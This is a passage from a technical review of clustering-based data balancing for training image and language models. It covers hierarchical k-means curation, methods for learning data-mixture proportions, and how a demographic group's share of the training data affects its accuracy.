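Once the hierarchy exists, the sampler divides its budget from the top down. At each level it applies the cap described earlier, taking everything from small clusters and at most n examples from each large one. Suppose the budget is 200 images and there are two top-level clusters, one with 1,000 animals and the other with 60 vehicles. The cap is 140, so the sample contains 140 animals and all 60 vehicles. If the animals consist of 900 dogs, 80 cats and 20 otters, the cap within that cluster is 60, which gives 60 dogs, 60 cats and all 20 otters.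 Drawing the 140 animals at random would give about 126 dogs, 11 cats and 3 otters.

### Results on photographs, satellite images and text

Vo and colleagues ran their main test on the 743 million web images left after they removed near-duplicates. The four levels of the hierarchy had 10 million, 500,000, 50,000 and 10,000 clusters, and the sampler selected about 100 million images. The table compares versions of the procedure, using a network with about 300 million parameters. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier networks misclassified, and iNaturalist contains plant and animal species, many of them rare. In the Oxford test, the network must find other pictures of the same landmark, and it is scored by mean average precision.

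| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | iNaturalist 2018 (%) | Oxford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 82.8 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 14.3 |
| One level (plain k-means) | 83.9 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 16.3 |
| Two levels | 84.5 | 65.4 | 73.8 | 24.7 |
| Three levels | 84.5 | 64.7 | 76.2 | 29.7 |
| Four levels | 84.7 | 66.4 | 75.7 | 32.1 |
| Four levels, no resampling | 84.4 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 26.2 |
| Four levels, balanced only at the top | 84.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 18.3 |
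| Four levels, images nearest the centres | 84.7 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 29.2 |
| Four levels, images furthest from the centres | 83.4 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 16.4 |
| Four levels, random starting centres | 83.0 | 47.7 | 69.0 | 25.4 |
| Four levels, embeddings learned from the pool | 82.2 | 39.6 | 63.0 | 28.4 |

Plain k-means achieved more than half of the gain on ImageNet-A, more than the density formula would suggest in hundreds of dimensions. Adding a second level of clustering produced most of the remaining gain. Choosing images at random within the lowest-level clusters worked slightly better than choosing those nearest the centres.

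The choice of starting centres and the choice of embeddings mattered as much as the number of levels. By default, the procedure starts k-means with k-means++, which chooses starting centres one at a time and favours points far from those already chosen. With starting centres picked at random, which mostly fall in dense regions, nearly all of the gain on ImageNet-A disappeared. The embeddings mattered even more. For photographs, the automatic method still depended on manual curation, because its default embeddings came from a network trained on ImageNet, which people had collected and balanced by hand. When Vo and colleagues used embeddings learned from the unbalanced pool instead, the result was worse than training on the whole pool in every column except Oxford.

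The comparison with ImageNet-22k, a much bigger hand-made collection, used a larger network with about 1.1 billion parameters. ADE20K tests whether the network can outline objects and surfaces in a scene, and NYU tests whether it can estimate the distance to each point in a room. The Paris test is similar to the Oxford test.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | iNaturalist 2018 (%) | Paris | ADE20K (%) | NYU error |
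|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 85.0 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 50.0 | 0.312 |
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 68.6 | 48.1 | 0.329 |
| Four-level selection | 85.7 | 75.4 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 48.9 | 0.335 |

The selection roughly matched ImageNet-22k on ordinary photographs and beat the whole pool on rare and difficult ones. It did slightly worse than the whole pool on segmentation and depth estimation. Vo and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the loss of images like those in the ADE20K and NYU benchmarks. Nine of the 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other interiors or buildings. They held 35 million images, or 5% of the pool, but the sampler kept only about 600,000, which made up 0.6% of the selection. Balancing helps with rare subjects by removing examples of common ones, so it can hurt tasks that depend on common subjects.

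The selection did little to improve fairness between richer and poorer households. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from 54 countries, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.7% for low-income homes and fell from 89.8% to 89.7% for high-income ones, narrowing the gap from 24.4 to 23.0 percentage points. Vo and colleagues suggest that the image pool may be too limited.

Vo and colleagues also selected 9 million satellite images from a pool of 18 million and trained a network on each set to estimate tree height. The selected images raised the average R², the share of the variation in height that the estimates explain, from 0.51 to 0.61. The gain was largest, from 0.34 to 0.53, on pictures taken from aircraft, which differ most from the training images. The average error fell only from 3.0 to 2.9 metres. The embeddings here came from a network trained on the raw pool, so the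 poor result with such embeddings on web photographs may not generalize. On text, the same procedure improved a 7-billion-parameter language model on all six tests that they report, with each of two web corpora.

### Larger collections

Meta used the method on a far larger scale for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They built five levels of clusters, from 200 million clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, and selected 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool.

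The final training data also included existing public data sets, such as ImageNet, and images retrieved from the pool because they resembled those in chosen reference collections. The next table compares the parts of this data in shorter training runs. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles.

| Test | Raw pool | Clustering | Retrieval | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear (%) | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
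| ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| ObjectNet (%) | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (%) | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Clustering gave large gains on species and landmarks but almost none on ImageNet, where the nearest-neighbour score fell. Retrieval did better than clustering on ImageNet and species, as expected if the reference collections resemble the tests. Retrieval's weakness is that someone must know in advance which subjects will matter. The full mixture was best on every test, but it contains ImageNet itself, so its ImageNet scores do not show how well the selection from the pool worked.

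Meta's pool is private, but Chaybouti, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *SigLino*, repeated the procedure on 2.3 billion images from two public web collections. They released the 200 million images it selected. To save computing time, they built the hierarchy from a random 1 billion images and assigned the other 1.3 billion to the nearest lowest-level centres. This took 12 machines with eight processors each, whereas the original algorithm would have needed an estimated 45 machines. They used the selected images to train a small network to reproduce the embeddings of two larger ones, DINOv3 and SigLIP2.

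The control was a random sample of 200 million images from the same pool. In matching photographs to class names, the network's average accuracy over seven test sets was 75.0% with the random images and 79.1% with the selected ones. Much of the difference came from one test, recognising aircraft models, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 71.8%. The average gain on the other six was about 1.7 points.

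### Better balance or just fewer images

A random sample of equal size is an important control because a smaller data set can give better results even without balancing. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, trained networks on random subsets of seven image collections while keeping the number of training steps constant. On 51 million satellite images, a random 1.5% gave an average nearest-neighbour accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 89.1% for the full set. The advantage shrank to 0.8 points with a linear classifier. On ImageNet, using half the images lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by 4.7 points at 100 million image presentations. On 15 million web photographs, subsets of a quarter or more did about as well as the full set in the longest runs.

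Vo and colleagues compared their selections with whole pools, not with random subsets. This probably matters little for the web photographs, because dataset size had only a weak effect on results for the similar collection. For the satellite images, some of the gain could have come from halving the data.

The clearest test on satellite images is by Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*. They used various methods to select 1% of an archive of 2.2 million images covering the Earth's land, and trained a new network on each selection for the same number of steps. The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with training on the whole archive.

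| How the 1% was selected | Classifying images | Outlining regions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal draws by latitude and longitude | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Hierarchical k-means | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Equal draws by land cover | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Equal draws by climate | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Near-duplicate removal | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| GeoSelect | +2.4 | +2.2 |

Pretraining on a hundredth of the archive's images, sampled using hierarchical k-means, slightly outperformed pretraining on the full archive. But recorded categories such as land cover or climate, where available, produced better groups than clustering did.

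GeoSelect, the paper's own method, measures how much the embeddings of small patches vary within each image, which balancing across images ignores. A satellite picture may show nothing but forest or sand, and a network learns little from such a picture even if its cluster is rare. Within a cluster, GeoSelect prefers images that have varied content and differ from others already covered. It gives clusters with many distinct images a larger budget than clusters full of near-copies, rather than aiming for equal shares.

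### When small clusters run out

Because the cap never repeats an image, it can balance the clusters only until the small ones run out of images. Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, ran into this limit with about 350 million small tiles cut from 37,096 scanned tissue slides. In a hierarchy with 62 clusters at the top, two dense regions held about two-thirds of the tiles. A balanced selection of 1% needs about 56,000 tiles from each top-level cluster, and one of 10% needs about 565,000. The smallest clusters do not have that many, so the large ones supply the rest. Every selection of more than 1% was clearly unbalanced.

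Balancing the sample at one level of clusters also unbalanced it at another. The densest top-level clusters contained the most subclusters, so drawing the same number of tiles from every top-level cluster meant drawing fewer from each subcluster in the dense ones. For example, if one cluster has 20 subclusters and another has two, drawing 1,000 tiles from each cluster gives 50 per subcluster in the first and 500 in the second. Drawing equally from the subclusters would instead give the first cluster ten times as many tiles as the second.

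Chen and colleagues responded by drawing each mini-batch of 2,048 tiles equally from the 62 top-level clusters, about 33 tiles from each, and choosing the least-used tiles first. Small clusters kept their full share because their tiles came up more often. The comparison below also includes a selection based on 266 recorded types of tissue and cancer. Both selections contained 10% of the tiles. The first score is average balanced accuracy on eight sets of small images, and the second is average AUROC on nine whole-slide tasks.

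| Training data | Batches | Small images (%) | Whole slides (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | Random | 79.9 | 82.6 |
| Selected by recorded type | Random | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| Selected by recorded type | Equal shares | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| Selected by cluster | Random | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Selected by cluster | Equal shares | 82.0 | 83.3 |

Selecting tiles by cluster outperformed training on all of them only when the batches were also balanced. This result is more impressive than it looks, because most of the tests involved breast, colon or lung tissue, which made up a smaller share of the selection than of the full data. However, Chen and colleagues did not train on all the tiles with balanced batches, so the balancing could account for the entire improvement, with no benefit from discarding 90% of the data.

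### Removing near-duplicates first

A cluster may be large because it covers a varied subject or because it contains thousands of copies of nearly the same picture. Removing near-duplicates deals with the second case. It also limits the density of the data, since no two remaining images can be closer than a chosen distance, but it does not equalize the number of images per subject.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IronViT*, combined the two steps. They first removed damaged files and exact visual copies from 85 million images, which left 79 million. They then divided these into 20,000 clusters and compared the images within each cluster, working inwards from the edge and dropping any image whose cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.85. This left 64 million images, from which they selected 40 million using three-level hierarchical k-means. After each stage, they trained a network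 for 100,000 training steps to reproduce the embeddings of several larger networks.

| Training data | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ADE20K (%) | NYU error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 85 million | 73.4 | 87.0 | 52.1 | 0.373 |
| Filtered, 79 million | 73.5 | 86.9 | 52.2 | 0.374 |
| Near-duplicates removed, 64 million | 74.6 | 87.5 | 53.2 | 0.371 |
| Balanced, 40 million | 73.5 | 88.0 | 53.5 | 0.369 |

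Removing near-duplicates brought most of the improvement on ADE20K, and balancing added a little more. On ImageNet-A, balancing cancelled the gain from the previous step. All these changes are small, and there was no random selection of 40 million images for comparison. Balancing at least let Huang and colleagues discard more than a third of the remaining images with hardly any loss. It also did not harm performance on outlines and distances, although it had for Vo and colleagues. Their sampler discarded about 87% of its pool, so the results may differ because of how large a share of the common scenes each selection removed.

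### Balancing by caption

If the images have captions, words from the captions can take the place of clusters. MetaCLIP, a 2024 method for networks that match images with text, starts with a list of terms from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words. It finds the captions that contain each term and limits how many image-caption pairs the common terms contribute. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes this as a single step towards a uniform distribution of keywords.

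*MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the same idea to microscope images, using recorded combinations of cell structure and cell line instead of caption terms. It keeps each image of combination e with probability

p_keep(e) = min(1, 5,000 / n(e))

where n(e) is the number of images with that combination. A combination with 50,000 images keeps about 5,000 of them, while one with 800 keeps them all. The method also adds rotated and mirrored copies of images from the rarest combinations. On average the formula has the same effect as the cap on clusters, but it needs no clustering and each image can be kept or dropped on its own.

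*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that balancing caption terms balances the images only if the captions describe them accurately, but many web captions are vague, and some are just leftover template code. It therefore balances the captions with MetaCLIP's method and the images with hierarchical k-means.

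## Clustered sampling for language model training

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Topics in these collections are represented as unevenly as subjects in web photographs. Source labels help little because a label such as "web page" covers almost everything. Developers therefore run k-means on embeddings of the documents, as Vo and colleagues did for images and text. They can then sample equally from each cluster or look for proportions that raise test scores.

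### Equal draws with a limit on repetition

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, introduced an early method called ClusterClip. It embeds the first 1,024 tokens of each text with a small model, runs k-means, and gives every cluster the same chance of supplying the next text. Once the texts in a cluster have each appeared five times, ClusterClip stops drawing from that cluster. If training lasts for T draws, cluster j supplies

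S_j = min(n, 5c_j), with n chosen so that Σ_j S_j = T

This method uses the cap described earlier, but each text can appear up to five times instead of once. With 1,000 draws from clusters of 9,000, 900, 90 and 10 texts, the three larger clusters supply about 317 draws each and the smallest supplies 50. The smallest cluster runs out after about 200 draws, so its texts appear only in the first fifth of training.

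Shao and colleagues tested ClusterClip on two models with 7 billion parameters. They trained Llama 2 further on Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and code, using 100 clusters. They also fine-tuned Mistral on Open-Orca, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 2,000 clusters.

| Training data | Test | Random draws | Equal draws, no limit | ClusterClip |
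|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Pile-2 | MATH, competition problems (%) | 6.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| | GSM8K, school word problems (%) | 25.6 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| | MMLU, exam questions (%) | 48.8 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| | BBH, varied reasoning tasks (%) | 41.8 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| Open-Orca | SuperGLUE, language understanding (%) | 62.1 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| | GSM8K (%) | 61.5 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| | OpenBookQA, elementary science (%) | 79.8 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
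| | MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | 6.60 | 6.75 | 6.90 |

ClusterClip beat random draws on six of the eight tests, usually by one or two points, but did worse on GSM8K both times. Without the limit on repetition, texts in some Open-Orca clusters appeared more than 30 times, and the model scored lower than with random draws on both OpenBookQA and GSM8K. No text in Proof-Pile-2 appeared more than 14 times, and equal draws without the limit still beat random draws on all four tests. When Shao and colleagues varied the limit on Proof-Pile-2, allowing only one appearance or more than ten gave lower MMLU scores than allowing five.

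Part of the benefit of clustering may come from the order of the texts. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used every text equally often but drew mostly from the large clusters first and the small ones later. On Open-Orca, this did better than random sampling on all four tests and better than ClusterClip on three. On Proof-Pile-2, it did worse than random sampling on three of the four tests.

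Clustering took about six processor-hours for each data set, compared with 384 hours to train a model on Open-Orca and 1,216 on Proof-Pile-2.

### One cluster per processor

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning*, use equal draws to save computing time without changing the training objective. Their method, CluSTER, is for fine-tuning on several graphics processors at once. Each processor computes the gradient for its part of a batch, and the system averages the results. With random draws, several processors may spend the same step on very similar examples. CluSTER tries to prevent this as follows:

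1. Run every training example through the model once. At each position t, multiply the model's last internal vector h_t by p_t − 1, where p_t is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Average the results over all positions and scale the average to length 1.
2. Run k-means on these vectors, with as many clusters as processors. No cluster may exceed 1.5 times an equal share of the data.
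3. Cut every cluster to the size of the smallest, keeping the examples farthest from the centre. To save more time, keep only a fraction r of these.
4. Assign one cluster to each processor, and take an equal number of examples from each cluster in every batch.
5. Multiply the gradient from cluster c by w_c = K n_c / N before averaging, where K is the number of clusters, n_c the original size of the cluster and N the number of examples in the full data set.

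The vector in step 1 approximates the example's gradient without a backward pass through the network. The product (p_t − 1)h_t is the gradient of the loss at position t with respect to the output-layer parameters that score the correct token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.2 counts eight times as much as one at 0.9, if their internal vectors have the same length. The approximation is rough because averaging over positions discards which tokens the parameters belonged to. When Kim and colleagues computed real gradients, they found them more alike within clusters than between clusters, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.046).

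In one experiment with 75,197 coding examples and four processors, the clusters contained 18,216, 21,283, 14,901 and 20,797 examples. Cutting each cluster to 14,901 examples kept 79% of the data. The clusters' weights were 0.97, 1.13, 0.79 and 1.11, so the smallest cluster supplied 25% of each batch but counted for 20% of the objective, the same share as under random sampling. Unlike ClusterClip, CluSTER therefore gives rare kinds of text no extra influence.

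The intended benefit is a less noisy gradient. For clusters of equal size, the variance of the gradient from a batch of B examples is approximately

- (1 − B/N)(V_within + V_between) / B with random draws
- (1 − B/N) V_within / B with equal draws from each cluster

where V_within is the variance of the gradients within clusters and V_between is the variance between the clusters' average gradients. Equal draws remove the second part. When cluster sizes differ, the weighted version has no guarantee of lower total variance.

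The weights also cannot correct for step 3, which favours unusual examples within each cluster. Kim and colleagues checked that the average gradient of each reduced cluster pointed in almost the same direction as that of the full cluster. They kept at least 70% of every cluster in that check, so it provides little evidence about more severe cuts.

They fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on the coding examples and Llama 2 7B on 52,002 medical instructions. The scores are averages over four tests.

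| Fine-tuning data | Examples used | Random selection (%) | CluSTER (%) | All examples, random draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 79% | 56.2 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| | 40% | 54.7 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| Medical | 63% | 47.7 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| | 31% | 47.3 | 48.0 | 48.5 |

Training on the 31% of the medical data that CluSTER selected took 0.30 hours, 69.6% less than the 0.99 hours for the full dataset. Nearly all of this saving came from using less data, since training on a random 31% took 0.32 hours. Selecting the examples took another 0.13 hours, which reduces the saving to 57% for anyone who trains only one model. The benefit of CluSTER's selection was a score 0.7 points higher than with random selection.

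This advantage may come more from the choice of unusual examples than from the balanced batches. On the coding data, Kim and colleagues replaced the farthest examples in each cluster with random ones and kept the rest of the method. The score at 79% of the data fell to 56.2%, the same as for random selection without clusters. However, individual test scores varied by up to three points between random seeds, so this result is uncertain.

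Removing the weights lowered the score from 56.8% to 55.5%. Sampling equally from the clusters also did worse than sampling randomly on the full coding data (55.8% vs. 57.6%). Preserving the original proportions worked better here than balancing them, perhaps because the tests require the same common coding skills as the training data.

CluSTER's largest lead over random selection came on a third data set, also of coding instructions. With 68% of the examples, it scored 52.3%, against 42.5% for random selection and 52.1% for all the data. Randomly removing a third of the examples lowered the score by almost ten points, which is surprising because similar cuts to the other two sets lowered scores by about one point. Something else may have gone wrong in the random-selection runs.

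Because CluSTER links the number of clusters to the number of processors, the amount of data it discards depends on the hardware. With eight processors, the smallest cluster was so small that step 3 kept only 41.6% of the coding data. CluSTER scored 55.8%, compared with 53.3% for random selection and 57.5% for the full set.

### Learned proportions

Developers can search for better proportions than equal shares by training small models on different mixtures. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, *CLIMB*, now called Nemotron-CLIMB. They divided a large web collection into 1,000 clusters and used classifiers to score the quality of the text, including its educational value and amount of advertising. They kept 240 clusters and reduced them to 16 by merging those with nearby centres. Adding five existing collections gave 21 clusters with about 800 billion tokens.

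The search for proportions has three rounds. The first trains a small model on each of 64 mixtures and measures its accuracy on a few tests. After each round, a set of decision trees is trained on all the results so far to predict accuracy from the proportions. The second round tries 32 new mixtures chosen at random from those with the highest predicted accuracy, and the third tries 16 more. The final mixture is the one with the highest predicted accuracy after all 112 trials.

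Diao and colleagues used the result to train two models on 40 billion tokens, beyond the 10 trillion they had already trained on. Two other methods in the comparison also learn the proportions. DoReMi runs group DRO on a small model and reuses the resulting weights, while RegMix makes a prediction similar to Nemotron-CLIMB's after a single round of trials. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and common sense.

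| Mixture | 350 million parameters (%) | 1 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Equal weight for each cluster | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| DoReMi | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| RegMix | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| Nemotron-CLIMB | 54.8 | 60.4 |

For the larger model, equal weights gave a little over a third of the improvement that Nemotron-CLIMB did. Nemotron-CLIMB's search used validation questions from three of the six tests, but its advantage over equal weights was about as large on the other three (2.4 points) as on those (2.5 points). One of the other three is a harder version of a test used in the search, so the two groups are not fully independent.

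The learned mixtures were far from balanced. When Diao and colleagues searched for the best mixture for science and mathematics questions, two of the 21 clusters received 97% of the weight, partly because they had designed the search to favour uneven mixtures. For a model trained from scratch, the search produced a more even mixture. Their explanation is that a new model needs broad coverage, whereas one already trained on 10 trillion tokens can concentrate on a few subjects.

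Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, adapted the clustering but sampled equally from each cluster instead of running a search. Their models use images of document pages to find the ones that answer a question. They embedded the pages, reduced each embedding from 3,072 numbers to 50, and ran k-means. They used a statistical test to choose the number of clusters, 14, and sampled uniformly across them to balance the subjects in the training data. Their largest model ranked first on ViDoRe V3, a benchmark for this task, in February 2026. That ranking also reflects harder training examples, changes to the network and the averaging of four separately trained models, so it does not isolate the effect of equal sampling.

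### Uniform and optimised mixtures

The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes uniform and proportional sampling as strong baselines that require almost no extra computation. Learned mixtures usually give better results but require many extra training runs. The best mixture may also change with the model or the training budget. For example, code and mathematics can speed up learning when the budget is small, while varied web text may become more valuable as the budget grows.

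The search becomes harder as the number of categories rises. Most methods try random mixtures, and with hundreds of categories these have to stay close to the natural proportions, or they would demand more text from small categories than exists. Each category's share then barely changes between trials, which makes its effect hard to measure. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, use more extreme trials. They put the categories in random order and fill the mixture from the top of the list, giving each category about six times its natural share until the mixture is full. Each trial therefore leaves out most of the collection. They then fit a simple linear model:

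predicted score = Σ_k β_k π_k

where π_k is the share of category k and β_k its estimated value. The final mixture takes the categories with the highest values first, each up to its maximum share.

The categories were topics and formats assigned to web pages, but the method also works for clusters. Baniecki and colleagues trained a separate model for each target test, with 1 billion parameters for the first four rows below and 4 billion for the last two. OLMix is another method that learns the proportions from small trial runs.

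| Target test | Categories | Natural proportions (%) | RegMix (%) | OLMix (%) | LinMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, science questions | 24 | 43.7 | 49.6 | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| | 288 | 43.6 | 44.9 | 43.5 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 24 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| | 288 | 54.1 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| MBPP, programming | 40 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 40 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 29.4 | 33.7 |

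LinMix beat the natural proportions on every test, sometimes by a wide margin. The older methods gained little with 288 categories, and RegMix's mixture for GSM8K did much worse than no optimisation. Each score comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain.

A mixture can also be too narrow. For HellaSwag with 24 categories, the basic version of LinMix used only four topics and scored 54.3%, the same as the natural proportions. A version that assumes diminishing returns from each topic spread the mixture over eight topics and scored the 56.8% shown in the table.

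LinMix does not compare its mixtures with equal draws, so the direct evidence against equal draws comes mainly from Nemotron-CLIMB. LinMix also tunes its mixtures for narrow goals. The mixture for HellaSwag, for instance, reduced the share of mathematics and code, but Baniecki and colleagues tested the larger model trained on it only on HellaSwag and one other common-sense test. They do not report how much its programming or mathematics suffered. Equal draws remain a reasonable choice for a developer who cannot say in advance which abilities matter, or who lacks the computing power for the trials. The 512 small models used for the last two rows took about 1,300 processor-hours, compared with 1,700 for one full-sized model, though the same trials served several targets.

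### Languages, dialects and groups of people

The ClusterClip, CluSTER, Nemotron-CLIMB and LinMix papers measure success by test scores. The last two also report a form of loss on held-out text. Shao and colleagues break down MMLU scores by subject area, but none of the four papers compares results across languages, dialects or groups of people. Nemotron ColEmbed V2 comes closer, because ViDoRe V3 has questions in six languages and the training data include translated questions. But its headline result is a single average, which could hide poor performance in one language.

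Developers of multilingual models balance languages using recorded language labels instead of clusters. Chen and colleagues list temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 for eight such models, equivalent to an α between 0.7 and 0.3, so none was trained on equal draws from every language. The temperature for one model, mmBERT, rose from 1.43 to 3.33 during training, which made sampling more even. Cooldown, the translation schedule described earlier, makes sampling less even as training proceeds.

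Balancing topics may do little to balance dialects. If the embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, recipes in different dialects will share a cluster, and drawing equally from each cluster will leave each dialect's share of the recipes unchanged. Quality filters could have a larger effect. Nemotron-CLIMB removed 760 of its 1,000 clusters before the search began, and any community whose writing fell mainly in those clusters would have lost most of its share. Shao and colleagues warn that sampling by cluster could also concentrate biased or toxic text. They relied on earlier filtering of their data sets to prevent this and did not measure whether it occurred.

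## When balancing demographic groups changes their accuracy

A demographic group may not benefit from supplying a larger share of a fixed-size training set. More examples usually make a model more accurate, but each example added from one group replaces an example from another, and the model may learn much of what it needs about one group from the others.

### A scaling law for each group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put both effects into one formula. A group's allocation, α_g, is its share of the n training examples, so the group has n_g = α_g n of them. Its loss is approximately

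L_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

The first term covers what the model can learn only from group g, the second covers what it can learn from any group, and δ_g is the loss that would remain with unlimited data.

If p is the same for every group, and γ_g is the group's share of the population, the lowest average loss across the population comes from the allocation

α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_h (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

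When σ is also the same for every group, the formula becomes the tempered rule with an exponent of 1/(p+1) and population shares in place of cluster sizes. If there are two groups and one makes up 10% of the population, that group should supply 25% of the training data when p = 1 and 19% when p = 0.5. Over-representing a small group can therefore lower the average loss as well as the group's own loss, because the first examples from a group reduce its loss more than later ones do. The formula assumes that the extra examples are new, so it does not apply to oversampling.

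Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five data sets, with separate exponents for each group. In one task, a network decides whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or by land, and the groups are animals and vehicles. The fit gave σ = 1.9 and p = 0.47 for animals and σ = 1.6 and p = 0.54 for vehicles, while τ was almost zero for both. By these figures, raising the share of animals in 10,000 training photographs from 10% to 50% would cut the error on animals from about 14% to 7% and raise the error on vehicles from 2.0% to 2.7%. In a population with 10% animals, the average error would barely change, from 3.2% to 3.1%.

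The result was very different for the task of predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For women, σ was 0.078 and p was 0.018. Increasing the number of women in the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing its total size would lower their error by only about 0.02 percentage points, although the estimate of σ is very uncertain.

Measured losses followed a similar pattern. Average loss stayed nearly flat across the middle range of allocations, though the losses of individual groups often changed considerably. Average loss rose sharply only on the two image tasks, when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the photographs in one, or when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin images in the other. Reweighting and group DRO also helped most when one group was almost absent.

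Developers could in principle fit the law to a small pilot sample and use it to plan a larger collection. Rolf and colleagues tried this on the task of predicting ratings from reviews of history and fantasy books. They fitted the law to 2,500 reviews from each genre and chose the allocation with the lowest predicted loss for the worse-off genre. On average, this allocation did better for that genre than equal or proportional allocation, without raising the average loss. But the recommendations were unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000.

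The law also assumes that extra data from other groups never hurts, which was false for the skin images. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving SONIC out of training raised AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Groups that do not need their own data

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula and colleagues asked why accuracy depends on a group's share of the data much more for some groups than for others. They trained a network on a random sample of a data set, then fine-tuned it on 11 sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They repeated this nine times for each share and did the same for many ways of dividing the data into two groups.

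They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, and fitted a straight line to show how it changed with allocation. A slope of 0.1 means that a group's balanced accuracy rises by ten percentage points as its allocation goes from 0% to 100%. In the examples they plotted, slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows the gain in percentage points, averaged over the two groups in each division. The tasks are to detect fluid around the lungs, malignant skin lesions and toxic comments.

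| Data | How the groups differ | Fine-tuning the whole network | Fine-tuning the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin photographs | Source of the photograph | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
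| | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Online comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Mention of gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The random splits suggest that changes of about one point are noise. By that standard, balancing sex or race made no difference on chest X-rays, but balancing sex made a difference of almost six points on skin photographs, so demographic balance can matter.

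The 0% condition is also milder than excluding the group entirely, because the network had already trained on some of its examples in the first stage. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch, the loss changed about ten times as steeply with allocation as it did when they fine-tuned only the final layer. Slopes were also about twice as steep near the two extremes, so a group's first few examples seem to matter most.

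Rolf and colleagues' law did not fit these experiments well. For one sex in the X-ray data, the estimate of τ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. A power law is hard to fit when the loss barely changes with a group's size.

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for why some groups are more sensitive than others: they were rare in the original training data, the first network was inaccurate on them, or their classes were unevenly distributed. None of the three held consistently across the data sets, though they may be right in particular cases. On skin photographs, all the correlations with sensitivity were close to zero. On online comments, the first network's accuracy and the class imbalance both correlated very strongly with sensitivity (absolute values of 0.93 and 0.95). The first network's accuracy also correlated moderately with sensitivity on X-rays (0.52).

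### Distance between embeddings

One proposed explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the network represents the group differently from the rest of the data. If men's and women's X-rays have the same distribution of embeddings for each diagnosis, a classifier that works for one sex will work for the other.

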